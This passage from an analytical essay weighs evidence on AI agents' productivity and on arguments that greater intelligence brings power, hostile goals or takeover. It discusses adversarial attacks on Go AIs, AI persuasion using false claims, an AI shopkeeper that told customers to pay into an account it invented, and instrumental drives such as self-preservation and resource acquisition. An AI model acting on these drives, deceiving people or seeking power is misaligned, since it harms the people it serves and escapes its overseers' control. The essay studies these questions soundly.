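| 35% (launching training runs) | 2.5 hours | 18% |
| 25% (code for serving models) | 2.8 hours | 8% |

When the success rate doubled between March and October, the time saved grew almost fivefold. At a success rate of 17 per cent, an agent saves only as much time as it takes to check its work, and below that rate it loses time overall.

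The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Fifteen minutes spent on instructions would cut the saving from 29 per cent to 21 per cent. If checking took an hour and a half, as it might with unfamiliar code, the saving would disappear. But if the researcher could repair a failed attempt in an hour instead of starting again, the saving would rise to 65 per cent.

Checking may take longer than the half hour in the example. OpenAI's GDPval paper estimated that its experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. Reviewing therefore took more than a quarter as long as doing the work, compared with a sixth in the example.

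Checkers also miss mistakes. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. If the researcher misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later, the saving falls from 29 to 17 per cent.

Even a modest time saving per task can be worthwhile, since the researcher can do something else while the agent works. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. But the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

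OpenAI's researchers evidently value coding agents highly. The company asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Infobae (2026) reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Nobody had to make either trade, so these answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of the size of the benefit.

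### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind contradict the benchmark charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the length of task that agents inside two companies complete successfully 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures come from ambiguous requests or broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates.

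Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers leave out the messiness of ordinary work because they need tasks that a machine can mark. He also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, and a company's own researchers may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. A tenfold difference would still account for most of them, reducing gaps of 33 and 41 times to three or four times. Messy instructions and unsuitable tasks could plausibly explain the rest.

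His claim about growth depends on the choice of 80 per cent. A rough check is to apply METR's formula to OpenAI's published rates alone, using the middle of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones). A curve through the two March figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 51 minutes, and one through the October figures gives about 2 hours and 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

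Both results come from the same data. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and moved the 50 per cent point much further than the 80 per cent point. The second figure is also less reliable, because it extends a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than either. Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both figures.

The evidence therefore supports Naam's claim that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in a company. The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow. They are consistent with agents quickly getting better at long tasks while the tasks they can do reliably remain short. That limit on reliability matters more than the rapid improvement to an employer who can't check everything.

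### When people feel faster

Many claims about how much AI helps people at work rely on those people's own estimates. To test how reliable such estimates are, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects in early 2025 and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

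The slowdown found in the first study is out of date, though developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Developers who returned from the first study needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers needed 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tended to drop out of the experiment. As developers come to depend on AI, fewer are willing to work without it for comparison.

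In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier experiment in mind.

The LessWrong discussion *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* describes one reason for overestimates. People who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now go quickly, but not yet of the tasks the model hardly helps with, which now take up most of their time.

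### From faster people to a faster company

The contrast between personal and company-wide gains is sharpest at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated how much more productive AI made them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an average of about twelvefold among users of the company's best internal model, while Infobae says answers ranged up to twelvefold. METR saw the polls while studying the company and considered them very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought.

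METR's own estimate for the company is much lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. It measures progress with an index that combines the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

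The two estimates can both be roughly right. If AI makes people twelve times faster at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the whole job would go only 2.2 times as fast.

METR (2026) made a similar correction for code. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before, partly because they had changed how they spent their time once code became easier to produce. In the simplest version of METR's model, a researcher's total output grows by a factor of 8 to the power β, where β is the share of working time originally spent coding. A researcher who spent half her time coding becomes about 2.8 times as productive, and one who spent a quarter becomes about 1.7 times as productive. The result hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, though the model assumes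 that researchers divide their time optimally.

The interval around 1.9 leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index measures work that is easy to check, so it can't show whether research with vaguer goals has sped up as much.

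METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. None of these explanations has been tested against a year in which Anthropic worked without AI.

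Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it used that right on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions, and it lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

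That is a real reason for secrecy, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgement. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, though it depends on them for access. The review did at least correct Anthropic's public account. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration.

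Outside the AI companies, even more of the extra effort in software fails to turn into results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and put the parts together, and users have no more time to try new programs. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, but a company that measured its gain in lines of code would have greatly overestimated it.

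### Better than experts, but not a replacement

AI researchers use "jaggedness" for the mixture of great skill and baffling failures that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strangeness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses, which would be more useful to an employer than a single score.

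Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and it told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

AI agents' research ability is also uneven. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But these authors knew the questions better than anyone, and their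 objections are consistent with the view of OpenAI's researchers, who still consider their own agents poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

AI's weak spots change over time. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said the company's coding agent, Codex, had contributed key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

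At any given time, a job includes the tasks an AI system does badly. Suppose a model outperforms a lawyer at eight of her ten duties, and the other two, negotiating and deciding which risks a client should accept, take up one day of her week. The firm can't replace her with the model, because someone still has to do those two duties. But if the firm employs ten lawyers like her, those duties add up to ten days of work a week, which two people could cover. Checking the model's work would also take time, so the firm would need more than two lawyers, but probably fewer than ten.

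## Testing the analogies that link intelligence to power

Suppose the law firm replaces six of its ten lawyers with a model. The model does most of the work, but the partners still choose the clients, control the bank account and can cancel the subscription. A system can be better than people at their jobs without having power over them, so step 4 of the argument for danger, from general capability to power, needs separate evidence. Nobody has yet seen a machine that is better than people at everything, so defenders of this step usually argue from cases that seem similar.

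### How to test an analogy

Someone who argues from analogy infers that two cases share a feature because they share others. Testing the argument involves listing the shared features, naming the inferred one and explaining how the shared features would produce it. The next step is to look for differences between the cases that would prevent this.

A doctor might expect a new drug to lower blood pressure because it resembles an old one that does. If both block the same receptor, and blocking it relaxes the blood vessels, she has a good reason. But if the new drug breaks down in the stomach and never reaches the vessels, the resemblance is no reason to expect it to work. The old drug's success shows that a drug can lower blood pressure, and the receptor provides a mechanism. But to estimate the probability that the new drug will work, she needs to know how often similar drugs have worked in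 trials.

### Gorillas and people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, and humans became the more intelligent species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do about forests and poachers. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

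Both cases have a gap in intelligence, and the analogy is used to infer that the more intelligent side ends up in control. The usual explanation for human control over gorillas is that intelligence let people invent weapons, farming and organized states, which gorillas could neither match nor understand.

David Chapman disputes this explanation in his book *Better without AI*, arguing that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which he attributes to cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman understates what early humans could do, since they had fire and spears and had spread across most of the world before they farmed. Even so, if a gap in intelligence were enough by itself, human dominance should have come much sooner.

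Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob has average intelligence, lives in twenty-first-century America and can order drinks from across the oceans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare Newton with Archimedes. They think the crucial difference was that Newton lived later and could build on more earlier work. A machine as clever as one person, with no access to what others had learned, would be about as powerful as Alice.

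Defenders of the analogy can reply that no such machine is likely to exist, because language models learn from much of what people have written. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a system trained on a trillion tokens has taken in as much as the worker would in 500,000 years. (Their essay says 5 million, apparently an arithmetic error.) Engineers can also copy what one system has learned to another in far less time than it takes to train an apprentice.

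Some knowledge is harder to pass on in this way. People pick up habits from each other, and a factory's owner benefits from know-how its builders never wrote down. Even so, Grace, who is sceptical of the overall argument for danger, guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. Chapman's objection corrects the explanation of human dominance, but AI may well have the advantage he says humans had.

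More importantly, people can build and train AI, test it before releasing it, and use AI tools, whereas gorillas could do none of this with humans. The more intelligent species also doesn't always end up in charge. As Grace observes, elephants don't rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment.

Russell's case shows that a physically stronger species can lose control of its future to a cleverer one, and accumulated knowledge is a plausible mechanism. But it is a single case, chosen for its outcome, so it doesn't show how probable the same outcome is with AI.

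### The novice and the chess engine

Critics often ask how exactly an AI would defeat humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a chess analogy. A novice can't predict a strong chess engine's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine, but he can be sure that he will lose. They argue that people can likewise predict that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing its plan.

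Chess ratings show how safe the novice's prediction is. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses against each other, a beginner has about 1,000 points. *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest rating any person has reached as 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best engines above 3,600. The expected score of a player who is d points weaker than his opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

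$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Carlsen at his peak would be 718 points behind the engine, which gives him an expected score of 1.6 per cent, or about three draws in 100 games. The beginner is 2,600 points behind, and his expected score is about one in three million. These figures are rough, because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

Skill decides a chess game because both sides start with the same pieces, see the whole board and obey the same rules. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". A club player who would never win an even game against a chess engine could beat it if it started without its queen and rooks. In any contest with AI, people start with nearly all the money, legal authority and power stations. But a real contest has no fixed rules, so a more able opponent also has more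 ways to win.

Even at a single board game, a program may be superhuman only against ordinary opponents. The clearest evidence comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. The new program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned to win more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

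The attacking program played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. When KataGo was allowed to search 10 million positions before each move, the attacker's win rate fell only to 72 per cent. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without help from a computer, to beat several superhuman programs. No single ranking fits these results, because the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo could beat professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

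KataGo's developers then added examples of the trap to its training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computing power the defence had needed. The attacker then won 92 per cent of games, up from zero, with only a slight variation on the original trap.

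The same researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, which used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games against it at one superhuman setting, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. Building a Go program on a different kind of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. More encouragingly, the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that defending against any single, unchanging attack was quick and easy.

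These experiments show that a program can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose reliably to one that has studied it. They date from 2022 to 2024 and involve programs that only play Go, so they don't show that the language models of late 2026 have a comparable weakness. People might be able to exploit such a weakness in a dangerous AI if they had a copy to practise on, as its developer normally would. But if a strong AI were used as a guard, a weaker system might also learn to get past it.

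Chess therefore supports a very confident prediction about who will win a chess game that starts even. Outside chess, the analogy supports a more modest point, that a person can predict they will lose without knowing how it will happen. Whether they should expect to lose depends on what each side starts with, which the analogy leaves out.

### Conquest by a side with better technology

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs as an example of a contest outside a game. The Aztecs had never seen a gun and had no way to guess what one could do. A superintelligence might similarly use technology that people wouldn't recognize as a weapon until it was too late. The analogy answers people who think they have covered every danger because they have considered every weapon they know about.

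The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs depended on disease and local allies as well as technology. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By the time he captured the Aztec capital two years later, smallpox had killed many of its people, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies were fighting on his side. Defenders of the analogy can cite these allies as evidence that a small force doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else if it can recruit some of them. An AI might also find people willing to help it.

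The analogy is weaker at explaining how a gap in technology would arise. The Spanish didn't need to be more intelligent than the Aztecs, because they had inherited ships, steel and guns from centuries of other people's work. An AI would have to develop its own advantage, starting from technology that people also have. Grace notes that it took the Manhattan Project about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. So she sees no reason to expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

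She adds that a moderately superhuman system would probably sell its work, as most people do, instead of keeping a private store of inventions. Its discoveries would then reach its rivals and any humans who opposed it. A system that had escaped its owners' control would have more reason to keep its discoveries secret, but it would have fewer laboratories.

Better technology doesn't always win, either. In 1521, the year the Aztec capital fell, warriors on the island of Mactan in the Philippines killed the explorer Ferdinand Magellan, although his men had armour and guns. Estimating a probability from history would require counting the failed expeditions as well as the famous conquests. The Aztec case does show that surprise and divisions among opponents can let a small force win, but not that AI would gain a technological lead.

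### Companies as superhuman agents

Grace's comparison with corporations, by contrast, suggests that superhuman abilities and imperfectly aligned goals don't reliably lead to catastrophe. Large companies have both and haven't caused one. People live with them, and many are glad that they exist.

She expects three replies: companies consist of people, who can restrain them; they aren't clever enough; and they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. The first reply identifies a cause of restraint. To poison a river, a company needs employees to open the valve, and one of them may refuse or call a journalist. It also needs customers, lenders and a government that enforces its contracts. If AI systems did the work, employees could no longer protect anyone by refusing, though the other restraints might remain.

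The second and third replies are also based on real differences. A company often needs days or weeks of meetings to make a big decision, and its departments often work against each other. An AI might decide in seconds, and its parts might cooperate better. But these claims about how AI systems will behave need evidence too.

Companies have also done more harm than the comparison suggests. The East India Company raised its own army and ruled much of India. Besides clever directors, it needed a royal charter, access to credit and many thousands of Indian soldiers to do so. It lost its territory in 1858, when Parliament withdrew the company's authority and the British government took over.

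Corporations show that people can live alongside agents more capable than any individual, partly because those agents depend on people. The analogy offers little reassurance about a system that needs nobody's cooperation. Anyone applying it to a particular AI system should ask whose cooperation the system needs and whether those people could withdraw it in time.

### Intelligence by definition and intelligence as a skill

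Some versions of step 4 need no analogy because they include power in the definition of "intelligence". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked to define the word and answering that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

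Legg and Hutter's formal measure also counts success at achieving goals, though it averages over many environments instead of covering one person's career. Under any such definition, "more intelligent agents can achieve more of their goals" is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about the world. It can't justify a prediction about a model that has beaten people at mathematics, because success at mathematics doesn't show that the model is intelligent in this sense.

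The alternative is to define intelligence as skill at abstract problems. Tests can then measure it without also measuring power, but the link between the two becomes a factual claim that needs evidence. The argument fails when it uses the narrow meaning to show that AI is more intelligent and the wide one to conclude that it will be more powerful.

Patel thinks intelligence in the narrow sense, meaning skill at abstract problems, is only weakly linked to power. The most powerful people aren't the best at abstract problems, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height. In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, but Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam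 engine, died in poverty. Companies are making AI more capable by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel doesn't expect skill at these tasks to bring much power by itself.

Grace cites figures that also suggest a limited effect. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She argues that the range of human ability is often wide, in reply to the possible objection that people differ too little in intelligence for such comparisons to be very informative about machines. In chess, for example, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while estimates of the distance from random moves to amateur play range from 400 to 2,800 points.

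These comparisons show that abstract skill isn't enough for power, but it could still be very useful. The best basketball players aren't the tallest people in the world, yet height helps a great deal. Patel sees a much larger effect in groups. He says that national IQ correlates strongly with how well countries do, because clever people benefit those around them. The causation may also run the other way, since richer countries can pay for better schools. But Britain, he notes, had many people like Trevithick and built an empire.

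*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming independent agents. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its view that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have confused the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor use capability and power instead, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations as directing AI becomes a growing share of human work.

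Narayanan and Kapoor's essay includes a diagram of the route from greater capability to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence treat more capable systems as almost automatically more powerful, so they focus on controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that capability brings power, and they look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world.

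A model doesn't gain power just by becoming clever enough, but people may unwisely give it power. For example, a company gives an AI agent some power if it shares its passwords with the agent because a competitor has done so. The more capable the agent is, the more tempting this becomes. Capability can therefore lead to power through ordinary business decisions, even if the AI isn't scheming.

### Whether intelligence helps with long-term strategy

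Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that one AI system could far surpass people in many fields, but they still doubt it would take control. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as increasing a company's value over a decade. An engineer can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world would require long-term planning, and they argue that intelligence helps less with such plans because the world is too unpredictable.

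Weather forecasting illustrates these diminishing returns. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecaster who measures today's weather ten times as precisely can forecast about 6.6 days further ahead (2 × log₂ 10). Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, so measuring a hundred times as precisely adds about 13 days in total.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive who uses AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human, if any, than an AI engineer would. People who want to resist a hostile AI will also have AI tools, so comparing the AI with people as they are today overstates its lead.

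Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. As evidence that they don't, the two cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Male doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, which is higher than roughly 80 per cent of men.

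The same figures also give some support to a link between intelligence and power, because chief executives' average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Also, medical schools select students largely on exam results, while company boards don't select chief executives that way, so doctors would score higher even if both jobs needed intelligence equally.

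The argument from unpredictability has a larger gap, because a planner that can change its plan as events unfold doesn't have to foresee the next ten years. A burglar can't predict which night a guard will fall asleep, but he can watch the building and go in when it happens. An AI that noticed opportunities sooner and acted on them faster could gain an advantage without seeing any further ahead. One reader commented under the essay that such an AI would also need only one strategy that worked, so the argument holds only if unpredictability would defeat every strategy.

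Chess offers some evidence about how people with AI tools compare with AI alone. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They presume that the person became superfluous as engines grew stronger. They could object to the comparison because chess, unlike a national economy, is short-term and predictable, but the example still suggests that a human partner's contribution can disappear as AI improves.

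Part of the essay is also out of date. It dates from the period of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and it argues that training becomes much harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time but 500 steps only 0.7 per cent. Since then, the time horizons METR measures have grown from minutes to many hours. They are still far shorter than a plan lasting years, and METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgement fits what Barak and Edelman expected.

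### Copies, speed and coordination

The best replies to Patel and Grace accept that one clever individual gains little power, but deny that an AI would resemble one individual. A reader of Patel's post on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model, all with the same goals. People need others with different talents to carry out a big project, and power goes to whoever can direct those people. The copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and they wouldn't have to win each other's trust.

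If 10,000 copies of an AI system each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do as much thinking as the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people. They would still need uranium, factories and time for physical experiments, but the comparison makes Grace's point about von Neumann much less reassuring. She acknowledges that a set of AI systems equal to a million human civilizations could probably take over the world, while a set slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't.

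The number of copies of an AI that can run also depends on hardware. Each copy needs computing power that somebody owns and pays for, and the owners will normally decide what the copies do and keep what they earn. A system that couldn't get more computers without permission would still have the speed of its existing copies, but it couldn't add to them.

Copies of an AI system share its faults as well as its skills. A trick that beats one copy of the Go program KataGo works on every other copy. People vary more, so an argument that fools one security guard may not fool the next. Coordination among copies is an advantage for AI, but an opponent who finds one weakness may be able to use it against all of them.

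Patel expects automated firms to outcompete human ones through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody. This is more modest than a sudden takeover, but AI systems could still acquire power this way. Who held that power would depend on whether people still owned the firms and understood enough of what the firms were doing to intervene.

### Evidence on persuasion

If power comes from getting people to cooperate, as Patel says, an AI could gain it by being persuasive. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and compare an AI persuading people to a person trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone, where being cleverer doesn't help much. Researchers don't have to rely on analogies here, because they can measure how persuasive AI is.

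The most thorough comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, since updated. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

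The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. This table shows how many points each group moved people's views relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

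| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could be chance. When the researchers instead made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared.

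The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can write. Without the limits, it sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across all 13 groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation across only a few groups, and the limits changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

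True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and how much participants suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This gives reason to doubt that people would see through a dishonest AI.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers. However, people have much less to lose by giving away a few pence than by handing over a password or a vote.

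The conditions suited the AI in some ways. Participants had agreed to spend several minutes reading messages from a stranger, which most people delete. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. The experiments also didn't test spoken persuasion, or persuasion by someone the participant already trusted, which is the source of power that Patel emphasizes.

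Most of the AI's effect on attitudes also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared. One conversation with a persuasive AI therefore gives it little lasting influence over a person.

However, an AI with enough computing power could talk to thousands of people at once, even at human speed, where it only tied with the debaters. It could also talk to the same person every day, and the study didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

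## Checking whether ability brings its own goals or autonomy

An AI that could win over thousands of people would still need a reason to do it. Step 5 of the argument for danger is that a system has, or will have, aims that conflict with people's, and scores for persuasion or programming don't show that. Some philosophers have tried to assess this step by working out what any highly intelligent agent would want, and testers have tried to assess it by giving models a chance to misbehave and counting how often they do.

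### Almost any goal with almost any ability

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph at right angles, with possible agents at nearly every point.

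Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve one goal as well as another. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess engine's score, the same search will look for losing moves instead of winning ones. Bostrom's examples include machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

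If the thesis is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be hostile. People who expect hostility often imagine that the machine would take pride in conquest or resent captivity, but humans have those feelings because of an evolutionary history that a machine doesn't share. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the covers of old science-fiction magazines that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists assumed that even a giant insect would be attracted to the women they found attractive. By the same reasoning, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be kind, humble or curious.

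One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and therefore do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. That would answer the objection, but Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it. He replies that an agent's other desires might override its moral beliefs, or that it might be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. He cites Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

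The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Knowing that a factory can paint a car almost any colour doesn't show how many cars are pink. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers for sliding from the modest claim that hostile AI is possible to the much stronger one that it is likely. How likely it is depends on how engineers build and train their systems.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, people could expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, but they learn from human writing and may pick up some human motives from it, both good and bad. Only the third method is meant to connect ability with danger, and it doesn't require knowing the final goal.

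### Means that suit almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help them achieve many different final goals in many situations. The goals he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

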